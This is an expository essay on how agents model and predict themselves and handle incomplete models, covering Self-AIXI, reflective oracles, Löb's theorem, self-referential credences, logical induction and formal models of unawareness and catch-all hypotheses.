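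Suppose a robot considers two policies for what it does at a junction. On the first, it checks its plan with probability 0.9, and on the second, with probability 0.3. It gives each a weight of 1/2, so it predicts that it will check with probability

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The left door leads to a junction where checking the plan is worth 10 points and not checking is worth nothing. The right door is worth 7 points. The robot values the left door at 6 points, so it goes right. If it had already seen itself check its plan once, the weights would be 3/4 and 1/4, and the predicted probability of checking would be 0.75. It would then go left for an expected 7.5 points.

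At the junction, the robot would compare 10 points with none and check the plan, so both predictions underestimate the robot. But if it expects to behave badly at junctions, it may keep avoiding them and never find out that it would behave well there. Self-AIXI therefore needs a way to explore actions that look poor.

Self-AIXI also needs an optimal policy to be among its candidates. Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as possible, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that their proof relies on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes a version that occasionally takes a random action, and it adapts a different proof to show that this version eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable result. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

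### Predicting oneself as part of a universe

Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI starts with independent weights for its policy and its environment, so it learns nothing about its environment from evidence about its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this restriction by having each hypothesis describe a whole "universe", which includes both the agent's behaviour and its environment. The framework uses reflective oracles, which allow its hypotheses to include the agent's own behaviour, as Joint AIXI's could not.

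The agent's own choices then become evidence about other agents that resemble it. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects these results:

- Cooperating gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points.
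- Defecting gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points.

The agent therefore cooperates. Causal decision theorists object that its choice doesn't affect what the copy does, and that defecting earns more whatever the copy chooses. The framework follows evidential decision theory here.

Its preference for simple hypotheses also favours universes with similar agents. Describing two unrelated agents might take two 100-bit programs, or 200 bits. Describing two copies of one agent might take only one such program, plus perhaps 10 bits to specify that it occurs twice. The second description is 90 bits shorter, so it gets 2^90 times the prior weight.

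The central theorem assumes that the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. Under this assumption, their predictions converge on the correct probabilities, and their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are related to those of others. The theorem does not guarantee that agents are right about these relations. A separate notion of equilibrium is based on the true similarities between agents. A further construction satisfies the theorem's assumption by using a class of hypotheses that contains all computable universes.

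### How much computing power these models need

None of these ideal agents could run exactly on a real computer. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates that approach the correct probability, but it cannot give a bound on how far each estimate is from it.

Wyeth and Hutter still count this in favour of a reflective version of AIXI, since one can stop the calculation at any time and use the current guess. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself is this easy to approximate. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. MIRI adds that such agents know every consequence of their beliefs. This makes them very different from an agent that has to spend time working out what its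 own program will do.

A robot with ordinary hardware can still use part of Self-AIXI's method. It can store a few descriptions of its own habits and adjust the weight it gives each description after every action, but this will not let it represent a habit that is missing from all of them.

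## What an agent cannot settle about itself

An agent can store its whole program and still be unable to announce correctly what it will do next. It also cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and some questions about its own credences have no satisfactory answer. If it measures a system that includes itself, it cannot tell some of that system's states apart. Each of these limits has a proof, but the proofs establish less than they may seem to.

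### Forecasts an agent can defy

The surveyor can refute the forecast "I will press the left switch" by pressing the right one. Critical agential ontology generalises this. Suppose *f* is a program that returns an action, and the agent can run it before she has to choose. She can then do something other than what *f* returns, so "I will do *f*()" cannot be a law of her behaviour.

The argument depends on the agent getting the result before she acts. Suppose she runs on a computer C and wants to know what C will do at step 1,000, so that she can do the opposite. If she simulates C on C itself, the simulation will finish after step 1,000, when she has already acted. A faster machine could run a copy of C ahead of her and send her the answer. But her action would then depend on that answer, so the machine would need the answer as an input in order to compute it.

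This argument does not refute determinism. Determinism requires the laws and the earlier state of the world to fix what she does, but it does not require anyone to be able to work out the result beforehand, let alone tell her.

Whether anyone can show her a correct forecast depends on how she responds to forecasts:

| Her pattern of response | If told "left" | If told "right" | Forecasts that come true when she reads them |
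|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | left | left | "left" |
| Compliant | left | right | either |
| Contrary | right | left | neither |

If an agent does whatever a predictor says she will do, the predictor can control her by choosing which forecast to announce, but if she does the opposite, it must either announce a wrong forecast or announce none. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent chooses how she responds to forecasts, so she can respond in a way that benefits her.

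### MacKay's forecast on paper

The British scientist Donald MacKay thought that you could never be obliged to believe a forecast of what you will choose. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay 1960) assumes for the sake of argument that the brain is a mechanism and that a "super-scientist" can calculate what it will do. The scientist shows you a written description of your brain. If it describes your metabolism, you can believe it and nothing changes. If it describes your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that.

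Now suppose the scientist describes the part of your brain that would take in the description. Believing the description would change that part and put the description out of date. MacKay concluded that the description might be valid for the scientist as long as he kept it to himself, but that you would be wrong to believe it. You would be right to believe that you have a decision to make and that it won't be made until you make it. MacKay called descriptions like the scientist's "logically indeterminate" for you.

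Major Hume, a member of MacKay's audience, asked about a scientist who works out that a man will choose prunes, just to be contrary, if he is told that he will choose porridge. The scientist tells him he will choose porridge and privately predicts prunes. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the man saw it.

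Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that a forecaster might be able to allow for the effect of the announcement on a choice too. In the breathing example, suppose that reading a forecast of *x* breaths a minute makes you breathe 12 + *x*/4 times a minute. A forecast of 12 would be wrong, because you would breathe 15 times, but a forecast of 16 would come true, because 12 + 16/4 = 16. It helps the forecaster that a breathing rate can change smoothly. No forecast works for a contrary person with two options, because they switch to whichever option wasn't forecast.

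In later exchanges MacKay answered that you are not unconditionally obliged to believe even a forecast of this kind. Suppose you will have porridge if you believe the forecast "porridge" and prunes if you don't. You would then be right whether you believed the forecast or disbelieved it. This is a good answer for choices that depend on what you believe about them, but it fails for a settled choice. If you are going to have porridge whatever anyone tells you, you would be mistaken to disbelieve the forecast.

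MacKay thought that an agent could never correctly believe a full description of its own brain, including that very belief. His reason is also incomplete, since quines show that a thing can contain a description of itself. The better reason is that no part of an agent has enough states to record every state of the whole. Fink concludes that the remaining limit is ordinary ignorance. While an agent is still weighing reasons, it doesn't know how it will decide, even if someone else does.

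### A box that flashes the other light

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict everything. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its predictions to a machine built to make them false. The machine is a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red".

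The box is easy to build. A program that takes in 0 or 1 and returns 1 minus its input does the same job, and it is deterministic. But if the past fixes the future, and the intelligence knows the past, it seems that it should be able to predict which light will flash. Karl Popper raised a similar puzzle in 1950, and Michael Scriven raised another in 1965. In Scriven's version, the device has the same information as the predictor and simulates its calculation, so speed matters. In Ismael's version, the predictor can have any amount of time and computing power.

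Part of Ismael's answer is that determinism does not imply that anything inside the universe could know enough. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if it is complete, because an object missing from the list might exert a force. Collecting more facts will never show that the list is complete. In relativity, anything that could have reached the predictor by now was within 10 light-seconds of it ten seconds ago, but something that can affect the box one second from now could have been up to 11 light-seconds away. A flash that started 10.5 light-seconds away at that time will arrive in half a second, and nothing near the predictor yet carries any trace of it. Ismael also holds that such distant events are no more fixed than the future is, but the predictor's ignorance does not depend on this.

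The rest of her answer concerns the prediction itself, which is one of the causes of what the box does. An onlooker who sees "green" go into the box can easily predict red, but the predictor cannot, because anything it could infer about the light depends on its own announcement.

This second part explains most of what is strange about the box. Even with the full circuit diagram and no stray flash on its way, the predictor cannot announce the right colour, and no further information would help. Ismael makes a similar point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who traces our sense of freedom to the fact that nobody can work out a decision much faster than by making it. Ismael's point is that even if someone could, the person deciding could learn the result and act against it.

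The two-valued program is deterministic and contains no contradiction, so the paradox does not support Takács's conclusion that determinism contradicts itself. It is a correct announcement to a working device that is impossible. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox has no bearing on determinism and shows only that one cannot predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

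### Trusting one's own proofs

An agent that reasons by proof starts from axioms and applies fixed rules. Suppose that a machine can check whether any given step follows the rules, and that the axioms include basic arithmetic. The reasoner is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Four theorems limit what it can prove or express:

- **Gödel's first incompleteness theorem:** if the reasoner is consistent, there are sentences of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.
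- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.
- **Tarski's theorem:** no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. If one did, we could use it to build a sentence that is true only if it is not true.
- **Löb's theorem:** if the reasoner proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

Löb's theorem is the least familiar of these. Its proof uses the same technique as a quine:

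1. Build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The reasoner can also check its proof of L, so "L is provable" is provable. Together these give a proof of P. The reasoner can follow this argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. It has already proved "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P".
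4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so it has now proved L.
5. It can check this proof, so it proves "L is provable". With step 3, it proves P.

Suppose a reasoner endorses "whatever I prove is true" for every sentence. It then accepts "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves that 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot endorse the principle in general. It can accept the principle for any sentence P it has already proved, because "if P is provable, then P" follows trivially from P. A second reasoner can assert that the first is consistent if it has this as an extra axiom, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

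The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that these theorems show that minds are not machines, because for any consistent machine, a person can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. But the person can see only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the person would have to know that the machine is consistent, which is hard to know of any complicated system, especially one that is supposed to be a model of that person. A reasoner also has a more ordinary reason not to vouch for all its own proofs, since it sometimes makes mistakes in them.

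The theorems do cause trouble for someone designing an agent. Suppose a robot wants to build a successor that will act on whatever it proves to be safe, and wants to know that those proofs can be trusted. If the two reason from the same axioms, the robot would have to endorse its own proofs in general, which Löb's theorem prevents if the axioms are consistent. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. They also warn that an agent that trusts its future self without any reason may put off a task forever, because it can always count on doing it later.

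Another example is an agent that uses proofs to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

Suppose P is provable. Then the agent will find the proof and take the $5, which makes P true. The first half of P is obviously true, and the second half is true because its "if" clause is false, and logicians count any such conditional as true. The agent can prove all of this about itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it then proves P, and it takes the $5.

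More time to think does not correct the mistake. The agent undervalues the $10 because it can prove that it will not take the $10. Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in this simple case, but in an environment that is harder to analyse, a misleading proof may be shorter than the sensible one.

### A credence that undermines itself

Alice's boss is insecure and will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She cannot pretend, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts this case from one of Hilary Greaves's. The case has the same structure as a sentence Michael Caie discusses, which in effect reads "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5."

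Let S be "Alice gets the promotion", and suppose Alice knows her own credences and knows that her boss will promote her if and only if her credence in S is below 0.5. If her credence is 0.3, she can tell that she will get the promotion, so her credence should be 1. If it is 0.5 or 0.7, she can tell that she will not, so it should be 0. Whatever credence she has, knowing what it is gives her a reason to change it.

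Suppose she settles for being as accurate as possible. Let *x* be her credence in S and *y* her credence in its negation. A common way to measure her inaccuracy is to assign 1 to each truth and 0 to each falsehood, then add up the squared differences between these values and her credences.

- If *x* is below 0.5, S is true, and her inaccuracy is (1 − *x*)² + *y*². With *y* = 0 she can bring this close to 0.25, but it always stays above.
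- If *x* is 0.5 or more, S is false, and her inaccuracy is *x*² + (1 − *y*)². The lowest value is exactly 0.25, at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1.

The most accurate credences are therefore 0.5 in S and 1 in its negation. These add up to 1.5, but the laws of probability require credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. The most accurate credences that obey the laws are 0.5 in each, which doubles her inaccuracy to 0.5.

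This is awkward because many philosophers defend the probability laws by appeal to accuracy. Caie has made a similar argument against another defence. Bas van Fraassen derived the laws from the demand that credences be "calibratable", which means roughly that they could match how often things turn out to be true. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that Caie uses a self-referential sentence to draw unwelcome consequences from this demand too.

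The usual accuracy argument compares credences while holding the facts fixed. On that comparison, Caie's credences do worse than credences of 0.25 in S and 0.75 in its negation, which have a lower inaccuracy whether S is true (1.125 instead of 1.25) or false (0.125 instead of 0.25). Caie answers that this comparison is irrelevant to Alice, because if she lowered her credence in S to 0.25, S would be true and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The question is whether we should assess a credence like an action, by what would happen if Alice adopted it, or only by how well it fits the facts.

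Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's way of assessing credences. She shows that in other cases it would require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and that its advice depends on how one measures inaccuracy. She suggests that agents should instead judge possible credences from the perspective of the ones they already have. This removes the argument for breaking the laws of probability, but it doesn't give Alice a precise credence she can hold while knowing what it is.

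Other replies don't require the agent to have a precise credence. Campbell-Moore also develops a theory in which an agent's credal state is a set of probability functions, and Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the agent should suspend judgement. Banning self-referential sentences would not resolve the case of Alice and her boss, which doesn't depend on such sentences.

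### Self-knowledge up to a small error

Alice's difficulty depends on her knowing her credence exactly. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that an agent with slightly less knowledge avoids it. They required only that if an agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that it does. They proved that some assignment of probabilities obeys the usual laws and meets this condition for every sentence of a language that can describe those probabilities.

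For S, this leaves only a credence of 0.5. If the credence were 0.48, it would lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and therefore certain of S. At exactly 0.5, the agent is certain that its credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but it gives only a credence of 0.5 to the claim that its credence is *below* 0.5. This matches its credence in S, as it should, because the claim is equivalent to S.

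The proof shows that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* also proves that any coherent assignment that meets the condition must give zero credence to the claim that it is both coherent and meets a version of the condition.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method a program can use to assign credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary Bayesian agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so they are immune to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose money. A real agent cannot work out all those consequences. Demski and Garrabrant explain that logical induction requires immunity only to bets that someone could find by a quick calculation.

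The method works like a market in which each claim has a price between 0 and 1 that changes from day to day. The prices must keep any trader with a fast enough strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose each day's claim is "Today's price for this claim is below 0.5." If the price were always 0.48, each claim would be true, and a trader could profit by buying it for 48 cents and collecting a dollar. If the price were always 0.52, each claim would be false, and a trader could profit by selling it. The price therefore approaches 0.5, until traders cannot reliably tell which side of 0.5 it is on.

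The error in a logical inductor's estimates of its own current credences also shrinks towards zero. The inductor becomes confident that its axioms do not lead to a contradiction within a million steps, or within any other number of steps that a program can compute for each day. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since it is not a proof that no contradiction will ever appear. But all these guarantees concern the long run and give no date by which the error will be small, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

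### Observers inside what they measure

In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. His theorem applies to classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

The reason is similar to why the small robot's 12-bit record could not distinguish all its states. Suppose a panel with four lights monitors the room it is part of. For each pattern of lights, the room has two possible states, one with a door open and one with it shut, and the panel looks the same in both.

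If a fifth light always showed correctly whether the door was open, the panel could distinguish every possible state. Breuer's theorem therefore needs the assumption that at least two possible states of the whole system differ only outside the observer. This is safe to assume for a panel in a room full of furniture and for a surveyor in a building.

The theorem does not identify any fact that the observer could never discover. The observer can learn about the door by giving up a light it was using for something else. Someone outside might distinguish every state of the room, but they would face the same limit in any larger system that included them.

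The physicist David Wolpert proved a related limit in 2008. His devices can observe, predict or remember. Each one has a set-up, which determines the question it should answer, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". Suppose the surveyor and her colleague each have such a device, and that any set-up of one can occur together with any set-up of the other. Then the devices cannot both be able to answer every question about each other's conclusions:

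- She sets hers to answer "Is his conclusion 'yes'?" If it works, the two conclusions are the same.
- He sets his to answer "Is her conclusion 'no'?" If it works, the two conclusions are different.

Both set-ups can occur together, so at least one device must sometimes be wrong. Every device also has some question it cannot answer correctly, such as whether its own conclusion is "no". Wolpert's argument does not depend on the devices' speed or the laws of physics.

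Like the argument about the red and green lights, this shows that a device cannot be right about everything, but not that it is often wrong. Her device may predict his without error as long as his does not also predict hers. It may also be right about the weather, the building and nearly everything else she asks about.

### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn thought that the surveyor cannot have a credence in "I will take the left door" while she is still choosing between two doors. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. The surveyor compares what would follow from taking each door, and a high probability that she will take the left one gives her no reason to take it.

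Levi also argued that if she is certain that she will choose rationally and that the left door is better, then she is certain that she will not take the right door. In his view, an act she is certain she will not perform is no longer an option for her. She then has only one option, so the advice to choose the better one is empty.

Another argument starts from the idea that we can measure credences by the bets people will accept. Suppose an agent is choosing between a left door worth £10 to her and a right door worth £9, so she is nearly sure she will go left. Someone offers her a ticket for £1 that pays £5 if she goes right. She should buy it and go right, which is worth 9 + 5 − 1 = £13. We can't infer from the price she will pay how likely she thought she was to go right, because the ticket has changed her plans.

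James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek disagree with Levi and Spohn. Rabinowicz replies that the betting example reveals a problem with using bets to measure credence, and that a credence can exist even if a bet would disturb it. Suppose an agent's colleague is 90% confident that she will go left, and she agreed with him before she started to think about it. On Levi's view, her credence would, oddly, have to disappear when she began to deliberate and come back when she finished. A credence could also be useful while she deliberates, for example if she has to decide now where to have a taxi wait.

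Some choices seem to require an agent to have credences about what she will do. Suppose she must choose between two doors, and a reliable predictor has put a prize behind the one he expects her *not* to take. If her credence that she will go left is 0.8, she should think that the prize is probably behind the right door, which is a reason to go right. But as she becomes more confident that she will go right, the left door starts to look better. She has no reason to prefer either door when her credence is 0.5. It is hard to describe her reasoning without giving her such a credence.

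Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own choices are special because they help to make themselves true. An agent can therefore be justified in believing that she will go left without first finding evidence for it. Ismael explains this with an oracle that displays its answers on a screen. If someone asks whether its next answer will be "no", either answer will be false. If they ask whether its next answer will be "yes", either answer will be true, so the oracle can choose whichever has the consequences it prefers. In Ismael's view, a decision is like an answer to the second question.

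In many decision theories, an agent cannot evaluate an act if her credence that she will perform it is exactly 0. An act's value in these theories depends on what she should expect given that she performs it. Suppose she is choosing between a left door and a right door. The probability of an outcome, given that she goes right, is her credence that the outcome occurs and she goes right, divided by her credence that she goes right. If she is certain that she will go left, both credences are 0, so the ratio is undefined and she has no way to value the right door.

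Demski and Garrabrant point out that keeping a little uncertainty is not enough to solve this. Suppose a robot is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It should then expect that if it goes right, its circuits are damaged. If it always goes left for this reason, it has never really considered going right. They discuss making the robot take each option occasionally, at times it cannot predict. But an unexpected act can have different results from a habit. For example, an employer who can read a guard's character might overlook one random theft, but would not hire a guard who steals habitually.

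The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Joyce, like Spohn, denies that being likely to perform an act is in itself a reason to perform it. Ismael proposes that decisions should inform predictions without being constrained by them. The surveyor first treats her decision as open, then works out what to expect given each possible decision. If she decides to exercise every day this month, she should still allow for her past failures of will when predicting how often she will exercise.

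A builder can follow the same order when designing a robot. The robot's self-model may forecast with probability 0.9 that it will take the left door, and the robot can use that forecast to arrange a taxi. But when it compares the doors, it should value the right one by supposing that it goes right while working properly, rather than by treating going right as evidence of a malfunction.

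## Leaving room in a model for what it omits

If all of an agent's hypotheses are false, updating can only shift its confidence from one false hypothesis to another. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and it fails the realizability condition.

### Confidence in a wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on. An agent considers only three hypotheses. In each, the tosses are independent and the probability of heads is fixed, at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in each hypothesis.

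Every pair of tosses contains one head and one tail. A coin with bias *b* produces a given pair of this kind with probability *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.21 for each of the others. After 100 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis has gained on each rival by a factor of

(0.25 ÷ 0.21)^50 ≈ 6,100.

The agent is now more than 99.9% confident that the coin is fair and the tosses independent, and further tosses will make it more confident still. It has the proportion of heads right, but it has no hypothesis about their order. It therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each one.

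As MIRI explains, Bayesian updating does guarantee that the agent's predictions cannot be much worse than those of its best hypothesis. The agent gave the fair coin a third of its credence, so it gives the whole sequence at least a third of the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis does. But that hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of only 2^−100, while "the coin alternates, starting with heads" gives it 1.

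Without realizability, an agent's credences may also never settle. If we remove the fair-coin hypothesis and give the other two 1/2 each, the agent's credence in the 0.7 coin rises to 0.7 after every head and falls back to 0.5 after the following tail. After each head, the agent expects another with probability 0.58, but the next toss is always a tail. MIRI adds that a misspecified agent's probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, and that it may misjudge averages, hidden variables and causes. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

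A few observations can badly mislead an agent. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01^5 (one in ten billion) if the kitchen is clean and 0.2^5 (0.00032) if it is dirty. If she began with equal credences, she is now 99.99997% confident that the kitchen is dirty. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive.

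### Unawareness and low credence

The inspector did not start with a low credence in contaminated strips. She had not thought of them.

Evidence can raise a low credence. Suppose the surveyor gives a credence of 1/1000 to a cellar under the fourth room, then hears a hollow sound underfoot that is 500 times as probable with a cellar as without one. Her credence rises to about 1/3. If she had never thought of a cellar, the same sound might have made her more confident that a floorboard was loose. A credence of zero also differs from unawareness, because a surveyor who has considered a cellar and ruled it out can say so when asked. Unawareness is hard to test for by asking, because the question introduces the possibility.

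*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will rule out his driveway. He does not know this, and he does not know that he does not know it. By contrast, someone who thought the regulations unlikely to matter could say that she was not sure.

They also distinguish failing to foresee something from failing to understand it. A doctor fifty years earlier did not foresee AIDS, but if someone had asked her what it was, she would have known that she did not know.

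### Why a standard state space allows no unawareness

Economists often represent knowledge with a set of states, written Ω, each of which is a possible way for things to be. An event is a set of states. "There is a cellar", for example, is the set of states with a cellar in them. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows that event E occurs, let U(E) be the set of states in which she is unaware of E, and let ¬ mean "not". Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

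- **Plausibility:** if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- **KU introspection:** she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. In symbols, KU(E) = ∅.
- **AU introspection:** if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

Most models of knowledge also assume necessitation, which says that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, or K(Ω) = Ω. The four assumptions together rule out unawareness:

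1. Suppose that in some state the surveyor is unaware of the cellar, E.
2. By AU introspection, she is unaware of the event U(E), that she is unaware of the cellar.
3. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
4. By KU introspection, she does not know U(E) in any state. "She does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so as an event it is simply Ω.
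5. Steps 3 and 4 together imply that she does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

There is therefore no state in which she is unaware of anything. If we drop necessitation and assume only that someone who knows one event also knows any event it implies, the surveyor can be unaware of something, but only in states where she knows nothing at all.

Some economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting an agent infer too little from what she observes. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt, a dog barks if there is a human intruder and a cat howls if there is a canine one. When neither makes a sound, Watson fails to infer that nobody came and still considers every case possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it. This looks like unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues calculate that he is aware of being unaware of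 the human intruder. That is a problem for the model because someone who is unaware of a possibility might suspect that he had missed something, but should not be able to say what it was.

### Levels of description

Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to using a state both as the theorist's complete description of a way things might be and as one of the possibilities the agent considers. If the surveyor has never thought of cellars, "There is a cellar" should be neither true nor false in the possibilities she considers.

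Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with several spaces that describe the world in more or less detail. In the surveyor's case, a detailed space might have four states, one for each combination of room colour and the presence or absence of a cellar. A coarser space has two states, "red" and "white". When the true state is "red, with a cellar", she considers only the coarser space's "red" state possible.

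This model blocks the proof at step 4. "She does not know that she is unaware of the cellar" is true throughout the detailed space, but it cannot be expressed in the coarser space. It is therefore not true in every state of the model, and she can fail to know it while still knowing everything that is true in every state. The model also covers several people at once, so the porter can know about the cellar and know that the surveyor is unaware of it.

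Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo took another route in "Reasoning about knowledge of unawareness" (2009). They added "there is something" to the language that describes the agent's knowledge. The surveyor still cannot know that she is unaware of the cellar, but she can know that there is something she is unaware of. Their first version did not allow her to be unsure whether there was anything she was unaware of, so they later revised it. A further question is whether she can refer at all to what she cannot describe.

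Suspecting that a model is incomplete can change what an agent does. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents who experiment to learn what causes what. An ordinary Bayesian agent values an experiment only for what it could reveal about her present hypotheses. Even if surprises have made her abandon several sets of hypotheses, she remains certain that the current set contains the truth. The paper therefore adds an agent who suspects that her set is incomplete. This agent cannot put a small probability on each missing model, because she does not know which models are missing.

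Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, doubt that we need to give up the single state space. In their view, the three conditions should hold in states that represent real situations, but not necessarily in states that the theorist includes only to describe what the agent is ignorant of. They construct a model with three states, one of them real. In the real state, all three conditions and necessitation hold, and the agent is unaware of something.

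They also find a new difficulty with using a single state space. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a single state space, "there is a cellar" is the same event as "there is a cellar, and Ω", where Ω is the event containing every state. Someone aware of the cellar is therefore aware of Ω. Since Ω is the negation of the empty event, she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event, and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event.

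Fritz and Lederman answer that "aware" has several meanings, and that the assumption about "and" is doubtful for some of them. A person may fail to attend to something she could easily think about, as when Inspector Gregory overlooks that the dog did nothing in the night. Or she may lack the concepts to think about it at all. Someone building an agent has to treat these cases differently, because a reminder is enough for a robot that can represent a cellar but never considers one, while a robot whose map has only one floor needs a new kind of map.

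### A catch-all hypothesis

The simplest way to leave room in a model is to reserve some credence for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories one has formulated is true. Suppose the inspector had reserved 5% for "something else" and split the rest equally between a clean kitchen and a dirty one. To update after five positive tests, she needs to know how probable "something else" made them. Call this probability *x*. The answer depends almost entirely on it:

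| Probability *x* of five positives on the catch-all | Credence in the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 1/32 | 91% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.03% |

"None of the above" does not imply any value of *x*. The figure of 1/32 comes from treating all 32 possible sets of results as equally probable. This turns the catch-all into an ordinary hypothesis, that each test is like the toss of a fair coin, although the choice may look neutral. In the case of the alternating coin, this catch-all would give exactly the same probabilities as the fair-coin hypothesis, so no results could raise its probability relative to that hypothesis.

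In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can always make sense of a catch-all. To understand "everything else", she would have to grasp the full range of possibilities and subtract the ones she can describe. They concede that an agent may entertain a catch-all, since people have credences in many claims they cannot spell out, but they see no good reason to say that rationality requires it.

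Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the catch-all but do not give it numbers. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability assignments to the evidence, and the catch-all as the set of all assignments that no explicit hypothesis covers. In the "silent" version of their "open-minded Bayesianism", the agent states only credences conditional on one of her explicit hypotheses being true. In the "vocal" version, she writes τ for her credence in the catch-all and *x* for the probability it gives the evidence, and leaves both without values. She can still compare her explicit hypotheses, because the unknown quantities cancel when she divides her credence in one by her credence in another.

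When the inspector thinks of the contaminated strips, she takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all and decides what credence it should have had at the start. If she would have given it the same credence as each of the others, it is now

1 ÷ 0.00032 = 3,125

times as probable as the dirty kitchen. The ratio between the dirty and the clean kitchen stays the same. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday use and the vocal one for moments when a new hypothesis appears.

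The philosopher John Earman worried that if every new theory takes its credence from a fixed reserve, later theories will start with too little to have a chance of being accepted. A reserve with no fixed size avoids this problem. But Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the agent's credences then apply only on the supposition that the truth is among her hypotheses. This is a problem for an inspector deciding whether to close the restaurant, since her decision depends on how likely it is that something else explains the results.

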